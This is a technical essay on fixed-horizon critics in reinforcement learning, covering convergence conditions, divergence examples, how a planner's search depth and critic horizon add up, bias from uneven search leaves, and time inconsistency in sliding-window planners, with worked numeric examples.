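Theorem 1 covers linear function approximation. Under its assumptions, the weights converge with probability 1. The agent must collect its data with a fixed behaviour policy that has some chance of taking every action in every state. The features must be bounded and free of redundancy, and the step size must shrink at a suitable rate. There is also a condition on the errors, meaning the differences between the current predictions and those the critic will finally settle on:

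$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error at horizon } h)^2\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error at horizon } h+1)^2\big]$$

The error on the left is in the value of the best action in the next state. Roughly, each horizon must be closer to convergence than the one above it.

The fixed behaviour policy is a restriction, because most agents gradually change how they act as they learn. De Asis and colleagues say that a similar result should be possible for a policy that changes smoothly with the weights. They consider the error condition milder than its counterpart in Melo and Ribeiro's earlier theorem for ordinary Q-learning, which requires a behaviour policy already somewhat close to optimal.

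Still, the error condition is an assumption about how learning proceeds, and it can easily fail. In the two-state example with every weight at 10, the left side for h = 1 is 19.8² and the right side is only 10², yet the weights converge. The proof needs the condition because it works by showing that the total squared distance of all the weights from their final values shrinks at every moment, which is false while the weights for longer horizons are still growing. The condition is therefore stronger than necessary, at least for prediction. Schmitt and colleagues prove convergence without it for a closely related chain of value functions that all learn at once, but only for averaged updates and evaluation of a fixed policy.

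Theorem 2 covers any function approximator, including a neural network, if it is "δ-strong", meaning that training always brings it within δ of its target function in a finite number of steps. The theorem also assumes that the targets change smoothly with the weights, and that training on a target counts as finished once another step would reduce the error by less than a fixed amount c.

The proof starts from horizon 0, whose predictions are exact from the beginning. Suppose the predictions for horizon h − 1 have nearly settled, so that the current target for horizon h is within ε of its final form. A training step that reduces the error against the current target by at least c also reduces the error against the final target by at least c − 2ε. If ε is below c/2, every such step reduces the error against the final target by at least a fixed positive amount. Because the error can't fall below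 zero, only a finite number of these steps can occur before horizon h settles. The same argument then applies to horizon h + 1.

These assumptions are also hard to meet. A neural network can get stuck in a poor solution, so networks in general are not δ-strong for any small δ. De Asis and colleagues reply that networks usually find good solutions in practice. Requiring a minimum progress c is unrealistic for single training steps on noisy data, and without it many small errors could add up. De Asis and colleagues suggest holding the targets fixed for several steps and measuring progress over the whole block.

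Both theorems also assume that the horizons have separate weights, so neither covers a network with shared hidden layers, where training one horizon can move its own target. If all 64 horizons of a critic for the two-state example shared a single weight w, the 1-step target would be 0 and the other 63 would be 1.98w. The average target would be about 1.95w, so the weight would diverge almost as fast as before. Real networks share less than this, because each horizon has its own output weights. De Asis and colleagues' spacecraft-landing network didn't diverge, so sharing can work in practice.

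### Stable and wrong

A small change to the two-state example shows how inaccurate a stable critic can be. De Asis and colleagues don't consider this case, but the calculation is short. Let the first transition give a reward of 1, and let the second state end the episode with no further reward. The true value of the first state is then 1 at every horizon, and the true value of the second is 0. If the agent again trains only on the first transition with γ = 0.99, the weights settle at

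$$w_h = 1 + 1.98\,w_{h-1}, \qquad w_0 = 0$$

| Horizon h | True value of the first state | Value the critic settles on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 944 |

The 1-step prediction is correct for the first state. The 2-step target also includes the 1-step value of the second state, where the agent has never trained, and the shared feature makes that value 2 instead of 0. Each longer horizon then almost doubles the error. The error stops growing at the longest horizon, whereas an ordinary critic's error would grow with every update.

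Theorem 2 doesn't rule this out. In this example, each prediction matches its target exactly on the only state in the data, so δ can be zero when the error is measured on that data. The theorem limits the distance between a prediction and its target, but the target can be wrong. This matters for a planner because its search may stop in states the agent has rarely or never visited.

Better data can keep the error from exploding in this example. If half the training is on the second state, the weights follow w_h = 0.2 + 0.396 w_{h−1} and level off at about 0.33. The predictions are still imperfect because no single weight can give the two states their correct values of 1 and 0.

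Balanced data isn't always enough to make fixed-horizon predictions accurate. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) includes an example with two states and two actions, where the agent sees all four state-action combinations equally often. Their features are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and each combination's reward equals its feature. Chen and colleagues use the example to study ordinary Q-learning, but the same equations give the fixed-horizon weights, w_h = 1 + 1.2γ w_{h−1}. At γ = 0.99, the 10-step prediction for the best combination settles at about 98, while its true value is about 38.

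Schmitt and colleagues give the general condition for this kind of growth. Each step to the next horizon multiplies part of the error by the matrix γΠP, where Π maps any set of values to the closest set that the features can represent on the training data. If the spectral radius of this matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, this part of the error shrinks toward zero over a long chain of horizons. Otherwise it can grow, and in Chen and colleagues' example the corresponding factor is 1.188.

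On randomly generated problems, Schmitt and colleagues found that the condition almost always held, while ordinary off-policy learning diverged in about 20% of cases. But these problems had as many features as states, so the critic could represent any set of values exactly. That is the easiest case for the condition, so the result is weak evidence that it holds for critics with far fewer features than states.

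Errors build up much more slowly when the values are stored in a table. On De Asis and colleagues' 19-state random walk, predictions for the shortest horizons soon levelled off at a small error caused by the fixed step size, and even the 100-step prediction did no worse than an ordinary critic. If every prediction is within ε of its target in every state, the h-step prediction can be wrong by at most hε, because averaging over possible next states can't enlarge an error. The two-state critic does so much worse because it fits its target in only one of the two states.

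### Other ways to prevent divergence

One alternative is a target network, a frozen copy of the critic that supplies the targets and that the agent periodically replaces. If the first copy predicts zero everywhere and training converges before each replacement, the first round produces the 1-step critic, the second produces the 2-step critic, and so on. A fixed-horizon critic is therefore much like a target-network method that keeps every copy and stops after h rounds.

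This similarity also explains why a target network is not always enough. Chen and colleagues show that it prevents divergence on Baird's example, but that learning still diverges on their own two-state problem because the error in each new copy is 1.188 times the error in the last. They add truncation, which limits every estimate used in a target to the range possible given the size of the rewards. They prove that ordinary Q-learning with linear features is stable with both changes, and that its final error depends on how well the features can represent the values.

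A fixed-horizon critic could use a tighter limit, because h rewards of at most 1 can't add up to more than h. In the example where the critic settles on 944, truncating the targets this way would reduce the 10-step prediction to 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91, which is still almost ten times the true value.

Older remedies change the update. Gradient temporal-difference methods follow the true gradient of an error measure, using a second set of weights to estimate part of that gradient. They provably converge, but De Asis notes that they tend to learn slowly. Emphatic methods give some states more weight so that the data resemble data from the policy being evaluated. This makes the average update stable, but individual updates can vary so much that learning fails in practice.

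Schmitt and colleagues compared several of these methods, along with their own chain of value functions, on a version of Baird's problem with rewards. The first function in the chain learns the ordinary value of the policy that collects the data, which is stable because the data match that policy. Each later function adds one step of the policy that the agent wants to evaluate. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over 100 runs, after the researchers chose the best settings for each method.

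| Method | Error at γ = 0.9 (true value 10) | Error at γ = 0.99 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-policy learning | Diverged | Diverged |
| Emphatic | Diverged | Diverged |
| Gradient, GTD2 version | 0.1 | 83.4 |
| Gradient, TDC version | 0.3 | 87.0 |
| Chain, all links at once | 0.4 | 72.6 |
| Chain, one link at a time | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the larger discount factor, three of the methods that didn't diverge were still far from the correct value after 100,000 transitions, so a guarantee of convergence is of limited use if convergence is slow. Only the chain that finished each link before starting the next was accurate, which matches De Asis's finding about the order of updates.

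This chain counts reward without any cut-off, unlike a fixed-horizon critic. It is stable because each value function learns from a different one. A designer who only wants stable learning therefore doesn't need to give the critic a short horizon.

### Divergence in deep networks today

Divergence is still a concern in deep reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-networks, which use a neural network for Q-learning, combine all three parts of the deadly triad. Training can diverge even with on-policy data, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) attributes the instability to several interacting causes in the targets, the fitting process and the changing network. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it picks the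 highest of several noisy predictions, but this explains only part of the instability.

Hanna explains in university lecture slides that each part of the triad is a matter of degree in practice. Agents can rely less on bootstrapping by adding up more observed rewards or by using a target network. Larger networks are less likely to generalise between states that should have different values. Choosing which past experience to train on can also bring the data closer to the current policy.

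Some recent work stabilises the network by normalising its internal signals, which keeps them within a similar range. Batch normalisation does this using averages over a batch of data, and *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that it works well if the network computes those averages in the right way. When it did, one of the algorithms tested performed well without a target network or a store of past experience. Another stayed stable with up to 12 training updates per step of experience.

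But normalisation can reduce performance. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) tests an early-warning rule for critics whose values are growing out of control. On a simulated walking task with four updates per step, the rule flagged 17 of 32 ordinary critics and none of the 32 that used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals separately for each input. However, in the pairs of runs where neither critic triggered the warning, the agent with the normalised critic received about a third as much reward as the agent with the ordinary one.

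These methods stabilise an ordinary critic without shortening its horizon. In their deep-learning experiment, De Asis and colleagues compared their critic only with a standard deep Q-network, so the results don't show how much stability a fixed horizon would add to a network that already uses normalisation.

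## How far ahead does a planner with such a critic look?

If the model and the critic are exact, a planner that searches d steps and then applies an h-step critic looks exactly d + h steps ahead. This follows in a few lines from the recursion given by De Asis and colleagues, though they don't cover this case.

### Adding the two horizons

Let V^h(s) be the most reward an agent can expect to collect over the next h steps from state s. The recursion from fixed-horizon Q-learning then becomes:

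$$V^{h}(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{h-1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,], \qquad V^0(s) = 0$$

Suppose the critic gives V^h exactly. A one-step search tries every action, adds the immediate reward to the critic's discounted score for the next state, and keeps the best total. That is the right-hand side of the recursion for horizon h + 1, so the result is V^{h+1}(s). A two-step search repeats the calculation one level higher and arrives at V^{h+2}(s). When each action has a certain outcome, d levels give

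$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_d}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_d + \gamma^d V^h(s_d)\,] = V^{d+h}(s_0)$$

A planner that searches 5 steps with a 64-step critic looks 69 steps ahead. Apart from ties, it chooses the same first action as a 69-step search with no critic or a 1-step search with a 68-step critic.

A planner's total lookahead is its search depth plus its critic's horizon, so a 12-step search with a 64-step critic looks 76 steps ahead. At the warehouse fork, with no discount, a robot that searches 5 steps needs a critic with a horizon of at least 195 steps to turn right for the delivery. With a 194-step critic, it takes the parcel instead, unless it searches 6 steps.

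*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes the general procedure, in which a planner evaluates a search tree and uses a heuristic estimate at the leaves to account for whatever comes later.

When outcomes are random, the search has to branch on outcomes as well as actions. Suppose the first step turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, and pressing the matching button on the second step earns a point. A planner that can choose the button after seeing the light values this at 1, while one that commits to a fixed sequence of actions, as TD-MPC2 does inside its search, values it at 0.5. The fixed-sequence planner still counts d + h steps of reward, but it may underestimate how much of that reward the agent can collect.

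The critic must also predict the reward from the best behaviour over the steps it covers. If it predicts the reward from some other policy, the planner counts d + h steps of reward but optimises only the first d.

### What search adds when the critic is imperfect

If the critic were exact, a planner would have little reason to search more than one step, because using a critic with a longer horizon would lead to the same choices. Searching further is useful when the critic is inexact, because it reduces the critic's influence on the planner's choices.

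Part of the reduction comes from discounting. If the critic is wrong by at most ε, its error can change the score of a d-step plan by at most γᵈε. In short searches, discounting shrinks the error only slightly, by about 5% over five steps with a discount of 0.99. A fixed-horizon critic can also be used without a discount, in which case the error doesn't shrink.

For a given window, a deeper search also leaves the critic fewer steps to predict. In the worst case, the critic's error grows in proportion to its horizon. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) models the errors along a chain of predictions as random noise that averages zero and has little correlation between steps. Uncorrelated errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. Under this model, replacing a 69-step critic with a 5-step search and a 64-step critic would reduce the typical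 error by about 4%, while splitting the 69 steps evenly between search and critic would reduce it by about 30%.

A planner only compares plans, so the critic's average error isn't all that matters. Orrico, Yang and Krishnamoorthy (2024), in *On Building Myopic MPC Policies using Supervised Learning*, point out that if a critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere, the planner still makes the right choice. They trained a critic on solutions to a 140-step control problem for a chemical reactor and used it with a one-step search. The first version fitted the training data well, with a mean squared error of 0.05, but the controller circled the target without settling. For the second version, they required the predicted remaining cost to fall appropriately along each optimal step. This version controlled the reactor better, even though its error was 16 times as large.

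By the formula above, this controller's window is 141 steps, or about seven minutes of operation. Orrico and colleagues call it myopic because it searches only one step.

*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested search depth in 1,000 simulations of a robot arm starting from random positions. Performance improved with longer searches for two differently trained critics. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018) describes how a robot depends entirely on the learned values at depth 0 and ignores them at unlimited depth. With a short search, the robot relies partly on the search and partly on the learned values.

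When the model is also learned, deeper search replaces the critic's errors with the model's. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines estimates from the planner and the critic to balance the two kinds of error. In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021), adding a critic to the planner generally helped simulated robots walk, but hurt performance on a harder task where a good value function was difficult to learn.

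Leaf errors can greatly reduce a planner's return. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues removed their penalty for disagreement between critics but kept their other changes, the average return fell from 387 to 206 on the balancing task and from 466 to 296 on a hurdle task. They ran each version only three times and the results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Leaves at different depths

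The simulated sequences so far have all had the same length, but many tree searches spend more effort on promising branches and stop when they run out of time. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates a best-first search, which keeps a queue of unexplored branches and always expands the most promising one. *Gaussian Process Bandits for Tree Search* (2010) describes a method for Go that grows a tree in a similar way, producing paths of different lengths.

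Using a single fixed-horizon critic biases the comparison between paths that stop at different depths. Suppose every step earns an undiscounted reward of 1 and the planner uses an exact 8-step critic at every leaf. A path that stops at depth 2 scores 2 + 8 = 10, and one that stops at depth 5 scores 5 + 8 = 13. The paths are equally good, but the planner prefers the deeper one because its score covers three more steps.

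This can make the planner choose a worse line. If the shallow line earned 1.2 per step, it would score 12 and still lose to the deeper line's 13, even though it would earn 15.6 over the same 13 steps.

The error can also distort the search. With a reward of 1 everywhere, expanding the leaf that scores 10 produces leaves that score 11, and expanding one of those produces leaves that score 12. A best-first search would keep extending this line and neglect the alternatives. If every step instead gave a reward of -1, each expansion would lower a line's score, so the search would spread over shallow leaves.

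Because fixed-horizon learning produces a critic for every shorter horizon as well, there is a simple repair. The designer chooses a total window H, and the planner scores a leaf at depth k with the critic for H − k steps:

$$\text{score} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V^{H-k}(s_k)$$

Every line now counts exactly H steps. With H = 13, the leaf at depth 2 uses the 11-step critic and the leaf at depth 5 uses the 8-step critic, so both lines score 13. A line whose episode ends early still scores less, as it should, because there is no more reward to collect.

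| Depth of leaf | Same 8-step critic everywhere | Critic for 13 − k steps | Ordinary critic, discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 100 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 13 | 100 |

With exact critics, the repaired search finds the best H-step value for any tree shape, as long as it considers every action at each state it expands. This follows from the same recursion as before, since a state at depth k has value V^{H−k} whether the planner gets it from the critic or by searching further. Expanding a leaf therefore changes its score only if the critic was wrong.

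The repair requires predictions for every horizon the leaves might need. An agent that has learned every horizon up to 64 can set H no higher than 64 plus the depth of its shallowest leaf. An agent that learned only horizons 8, 16, 24 and so on to save computation can't score leaves at every depth, and one that used Monte Carlo to learn only the longest horizon can't use the repair.

Approximate critics leave a smaller bias. If each step of horizon adds 0.05 to the overestimate, the 11-step critic is too high by 0.55 and the 8-step critic by 0.40. The shallow line then has an unfair advantage of 0.15, whereas the deep line had one of 3 points before.

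Some existing methods keep the window constant in other ways. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (2020) continues the simulation from each new leaf, usually with random actions, until the whole path is H steps long. However, a random continuation gives less information about the best that the agent could do. *Gaussian Process Bandits for Tree Search* makes all paths the same length by growing each one to full depth before starting the next.

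*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) comes closest to the repair, though it uses the idea to train a critic, not to score a search tree. Its critic takes the current time t as an input and predicts the reward over the remaining T − t steps. Each training target adds n observed rewards to the critic's prediction at time t + n, so every target ends at the same time T.

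### Why an ordinary critic avoids the problem

An exact discounted critic includes all later reward, so the leaf's depth doesn't change which rewards the score covers. With a reward of 1 at every step and a discount of 0.99, every state is worth 100. A leaf at depth 2 contributes 98.01 and the search contributes 1.99, for a total of 100. At depth 5, they contribute 95.10 and 4.90, which also total 100. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (2026) uses this property when it defines the value of a node at any depth as the value of its best infinite continuation.

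A learned ordinary critic usually predicts the return of a learned policy, which may be worse than the planner. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) explains that stopping a planned sequence earlier replaces more of the planner's actions with the policy's, so the expected return depends on where the planner stops. The method scores each sequence at several depths and averages the results, which favours plans that still score well if the policy takes over early.

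Averaging in this way with one fixed-horizon critic would make the cut-off gradual. If a planner averaged over depths 1 to 5 with an 8-step critic, rewards up to step 9 would count in full, and the weight would then fall by a fifth of its full value per step, reaching zero at step 14. Using the H − k critic at each depth k would make the cut-off sharp again.

### What current planners do

Designers normally put a critic at the leaves of a short search to account for value beyond the search's horizon. *Soft MPCritic* (Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah, 2026) does this for a simulated drone that has to fly laps around a ring while avoiding obstacles and keeping its tilt and speed within limits. The planner simulates 1,000 action sequences of 20 steps each, and a learned function estimates all the cost after that. Using this function and a learned model, the drone learned to complete laps reliably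 within the limits in at most 200,000 steps of experience. A 20-step planner without the function couldn't do so even with a perfect model.

Banker and colleagues train the critic to predict one observed cost plus the planner's estimate from the next state, which adds the costs of 20 simulated steps to the critic's current prediction. If the critic started at zero and finished learning before each new round of targets, its horizon would grow by 21 steps per round, to 210 after ten rounds, and extend the planner's reach by the same amount. Nothing in the method stops this growth, although the discount makes distant costs count less. When they shortened the search to 5 steps, the drone learned more slowly but still performed well after 2 million steps.

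A critic serves the same purpose in a planner that takes over when a robot's learned policy proposes an unsafe action. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. The two routes look equally good as far as the search reaches, but a puddle further on makes the right-hand one worse. The planner chooses the left because its critic accounts for the puddle. A fixed-horizon critic would lead to the same choice only if the puddle lay within its h steps.

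Recent descendants of TD-MPC2, such as *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), also score each simulated sequence with an ordinary critic at its end. TD-MPC2's sequences all have the same length, so a designer could replace the ordinary critic with a single fixed-horizon one without causing uneven leaves. A 3-step search with a 64-step critic would give a window of 67 decisions.

### A planner with a fixed-horizon critic

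At least one published planner deliberately uses a fixed-horizon critic. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) presents a method for controlling robots using only recorded data. It trains a model of the environment, a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour, and a critic that predicts the undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps. The planner uses the imitation policy to propose action sequences, runs them all through the model to the same depth, and adds the critic's prediction at the end to each sequence's score. It then averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those with higher scores, and executes the first action of the average.

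Argenson and Dulac-Arnold chose a fixed horizon to avoid bootstrapping, not to make the critic short-sighted, and they describe the critic as a way to extend the planner's horizon. They fitted it directly to the recorded rewards, so it predicts what the controller that generated the data would earn after the search ends, rather than the most the planner could earn.

They also tested the planner without the critic, choosing the best settings separately for each version. The table shows the search depth and average score for some of their largest data sets. Scores are not comparable between tasks.

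| Task | Best depth with critic | Score | Best depth without critic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 64 | 846 | 128 | 823 |
| Four-legged walking | 8 | 995 | 16 | 984 |
| Two-legged walking | 4 | 909 | 16 | 834 |
| HalfCheetah running, mixed-quality expert data | 2 | 12,851 | 40 | 7,220 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 16 | 2,910 | 32 | 3,016 |

In all five rows the planner needed less search when it had the critic, as the d + h formula suggests. Searching less deeply also saves time. On the two-legged task, the planner could make 106 decisions per second at depth 4 but only 71 at depth 8. However, the critic didn't always improve the score, and on some of the smaller data sets the planner searched deeper with the critic than without it.

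The paper uses the same letter for the search depth and the critic's horizon. If they are equal, the window is twice the search depth, which would fit the three rows where removing the critic doubled the best depth. But the depths in those rows are all powers of two, so the match may be a coincidence.

A follow-up, *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021), also adds a learned value to the end of each simulated sequence, but it returns to an ordinary critic trained by bootstrapping with a discount, so the window no longer has a fixed end. No planner from 2025 or 2026 seems to deliberately use a fixed-horizon critic at its leaves, though a limited search of the literature could have missed one.

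## Is such a planner myopic if its critic is exact?

If the model and the critic are exact, the planner is myopic in each separate decision, because rewards beyond the window don't affect what it does now. But the planner decides again at every step, and each time its window reaches one step further. The critic doesn't account for this, so it can be wrong about what the agent will do next. If the critic predicted those later actions correctly, rewards beyond the window could again affect the current decision.

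### A test for the cut-off

One can test whether a planner ignores everything after step H by changing rewards that it could receive only after step H, recomputing the critic, and checking whether the planner's choice in some state changes. The planner has a strict cut-off if no such change in rewards, however large, ever affects its choice.

The test can only change rewards that the agent cannot reach within the window. Rewards normally depend on states and actions, not on time, so changing one changes it every time the agent collects it. For a warehouse robot with a 10-step window, the test can change the reward for the delivery at step 200, but not for the parcel two steps into the left corridor, because a robot at the fork can collect that parcel within the window.

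An ordinary critic fails the test for every H, because a large enough reward after step H can outweigh any discount. Fixed-horizon Q-values pass because each horizon adds one step of reward to the horizon below, so the H-step value can't depend on rewards after step H. A planner that searches d steps and then uses an h-step critic also passes, with H = d + h.

This argument relies on the window shrinking inside the calculation, so that the agent makes all its later choices by counting rewards only up to the same final step. If the agent also counted rewards at step H + 1 when making its next choice, a reward there could change that choice, and with it the value of acting now.

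### Two states and a change of mind

The real agent uses a sliding window, so its next choice takes step H + 1 into account. Failing to account for this made a 200-step critic too pessimistic just before the warehouse fork, but it can also make a critic too optimistic.

Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, with no discount. In A it can stay, for a reward of 0.5, or go to B, for a reward of 0. In B it can take a reward of 3, but it then incurs a penalty of 5 on the following step before it returns to A. It can also go directly from B to A, for a reward of 0. The agent has a window of two steps, and it doesn't matter how they are divided between search and critic.

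From A, staying twice earns 1, while going to B and grabbing earns 3, so the agent goes to B. In B, its two-step window includes the penalty. Grabbing is now worth 3 − 5 = −2, while leaving and then staying in A is worth 0.5, so the agent leaves. Back in A, it faces the same choice and goes to B again, so it travels back and forth forever and earns nothing.

| Window | Value of staying in A | Value of going | Choice in A | Choice in B | Reward per step, starting in A |
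|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Stay | Grab | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go | Leave | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Stay | Leave | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Stay | Leave | 0.5 |

Every window except 2 leads the agent to stay in A, which is also the best long-run choice. With a window of 3, the value of 3.5 for staying comes from a plan to stay once, then go, then grab. One step later the agent makes the same plan again, so it stays again. Its prediction is as wrong as the 2-step agent's, but postponing the trip does no harm because staying is better in the long run.

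Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which a longer window leads to a worse result. In their three-step decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. The agent in that problem makes a single choice, and the decisive reward lies outside the two-step window. In contrast, the agent that moves between A and B sees the penalty in time to avoid it, and earns nothing because it keeps starting a plan and then abandoning it.

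The critic's value of three points is the most that any agent could earn in two steps from A, and this agent could earn it by carrying out its plan. The value is wrong only as a forecast of what the agent will do. Replacing the critic with more search wouldn't help, since a two-step search also assumes that the agent will grab.

### If the critic predicts the agent's real choices

The obvious fix is a critic that adds up the same two rewards but uses the choice the agent will actually make in B. Such a critic could arise by accident, because an agent that fitted its predictions to the rewards it collected would soon learn that going to B earns nothing.

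In B, grabbing is still worth −2. Leaving is worth at least 0, whatever the agent does next in A, so the agent leaves. In A, going is therefore worth 0 and staying is worth at least 0.5. The agent stays and earns 0.5 on every step.

To apply the test, we change the penalty from −5 to 0. From A, the agent could reach the penalty only on the third step, one step beyond its window. But from B the penalty is inside the window, and without it grabbing is worth 3. The agent would now grab in B, so going from A is worth 3 and staying is worth at most 1. The choice in A changes from "stay" to "go", so the planner fails the test.

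| What the critic assumes about B | Choice in A, penalty of 5 | Choice in A, no penalty | Strict cut-off? | Right about B with the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the best action for the one step left | Go | Go | Yes | No |
| The agent does what it will really do | Stay | Go | No | Yes |

As long as the agent reconsiders at every step, no critic in this example can both have a strict cut-off and be right about the agent's next choice. The critic that is right about it responds to later rewards. This is useful here because, without the penalty, a round trip earns 3 points in three steps, twice as much per step as staying. Both critics count exactly two rewards, so the number of rewards a critic counts doesn't determine whether the planner has a strict cut-off.

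The conflict arises only when the best action depends on how many steps are left. If the agent would make the same choice in B with one step left as with two, the shrinking-window critic would be right about that choice. In the random grids of De Asis and colleagues, the longer horizons mostly agreed, but the final steps of a plan still rely on short-horizon choices that a sliding-window agent may never make.

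### How far the later rewards can reach

The choice in B depends partly on what the agent will do after B, which depends on rewards one step later still. Through this chain of choices, rewards far beyond the window can influence the current choice. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent walks along an endless corridor. At step t, the agent can take a reward of t/(t + 1) points and earn nothing more, or walk on and earn nothing on that step. The rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

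With a two-step window and the usual shrinking-window assumption, the agent always walks on because the next payment is slightly larger than the present one. It therefore never takes a payment, which Lattimore and Hutter describe as the worst possible result of this kind of planning. An agent with an ordinary discount of 0.9 instead walks on twice and then takes a payment of 3/4.

Now suppose the agent predicts its own choices correctly and, unlike in Lattimore and Hutter's example, the corridor ends at step 1,000. At step 1,000 the agent will take the payment. At step 999 it will walk on, because it knows it will take the larger payment next. At step 998 it will take the payment, because it knows it would walk on at step 999 and so receive nothing within its two-step window. The choices alternate back to step 1, where the agent walks on. If the corridor had 1,001 steps, the pattern would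 shift by one and the agent would take the payment at step 1, so a payment a thousand steps away can change the first choice of an agent that counts only two steps of reward.

The original corridor is endless, so it has no last step to start from. Lattimore and Hutter find two patterns of behaviour consistent with correct self-prediction: taking the payment at every odd step, or taking it at every even step. Starting from step 1, the agent would earn 1/2 under one pattern and 2/3 under the other. They prove that at least one consistent pattern exists under fairly general conditions, but it needn't be unique.

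The agent that moves between A and B has the same problem if the penalty is 2.75. Grabbing is then worth 0.25 over two steps. If the agent expects to stay whenever it is in A, leaving B is worth 0.5, so it leaves, and staying in A is the right choice. If it expects to go whenever it is in A, leaving B is worth 0, so it grabs, and going is the right choice. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, but staying earns 0.5 per step, while going and grabbing earns only about 0.08. A critic trained on the agent's own behaviour could settle on either behaviour, perhaps depending on how the agent behaved early in training.

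Farquhar and colleagues noticed this dependence when they extended their method to windows of more than one step. Their multi-step objective averages over the actions the policy takes, so rewards after the horizon shape the policy's later actions, which affect the return inside the horizon. They describe this coupling as complicated and hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising the later rewards directly. The corridor example supports their view that the coupling is complicated and hard to predict. Whether it is benign depends on the task, and they don't prove that it is.

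They also treat running value iteration for a given number of steps as equivalent to this objective, but the two can disagree. Value iteration computes the shrinking-window values, so in the A and B example it leads the agent to go, while an agent that maximises two steps of reward and correctly expects its own later choices stays. With a one-step window the two methods agree, because there is no later choice to predict, so the coupling doesn't affect their theorem about control incentives, which covers only that case.

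### Time inconsistency

Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time, gives less weight to later consumption, and reconsiders the plan as time passes. Strotz showed that the person will generally abandon the plan that seemed best at the start, even if nothing unexpected happens, which is called time inconsistency.

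The exception is a person who discounts at a constant rate. When they decide in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958, they give the two years the same relative weights as they will in 1957, so they have no reason to change the plan. An ordinary critic also discounts at a constant rate.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a more general rule that also covers agents whose weights change with age. An agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when its later weights on the remaining steps are proportional to its original ones. A fixed deadline satisfies this rule because steps before the deadline always have a weight of 1 and steps after it always have a weight of 0. A sliding window violates the rule because the weights change as the agent moves. With a window of two, steps 2 and 3 have weights of 1 and 0 from A, but both have a weight of 1 one move later.

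*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) draws the same contrast between a sliding horizon and a fixed lifetime. It attributes the inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent mispredicts its own actions. But this error is useful to a designer who wants a strict cut-off, because it keeps later rewards out of the present choice.

Discounting inside the window reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lattimore and Hutter give an upper bound on the agent's loss, measured by its original weights, that depends on how much the weights change from one step to the next. If the agent discounts heavily and the window is long, a step entering the window has almost no weight, so the bound is small. Without a discount, each new step's weight jumps from 0 to 1, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

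Strotz describes three ways a person might deal with the inconsistency, and each corresponds to a kind of planner. A person who doesn't recognise it keeps making plans and dropping them, like an agent with a shrinking-window critic. A person who recognises it can choose the best plan among those they will carry out, as an agent does if it predicts its own choices. The third option is to remove the chance to reconsider, as in the lines from the *Odyssey* that open the paper, where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

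A planner can commit to its two-step plan by finishing it before making a new one. The critic is then right about the next choice, and decisions at the start of each plan still have a strict cut-off. The conflict between the two properties therefore affects only agents that replan before the window ends. In this example, however, commitment lowers the total reward. From A, the agent goes and grabs. It then incurs the penalty, stays in A for one step to complete its second plan, and starts again. Over those four steps it earns 0 + 3 − 5 + 0.5 = −1.5, whereas the agent that replans after each step breaks even.

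Sliding windows are still common in practice. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, then search again after each move. They say serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games reward postponement as the corridor does. They offer this as an impression and don't measure how often the inconsistency occurs.

### When a short window finds the long-run choice

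An agent with a strict cut-off can still look far-sighted. If the window is long enough for the task, its first action can be the same as that of an agent with an unlimited horizon. Turnpike theorems establish this. They take their name from the American word for a toll road, because drivers on a long journey may join the same main road whatever their destination, and only the last part of the route depends on where they are going.

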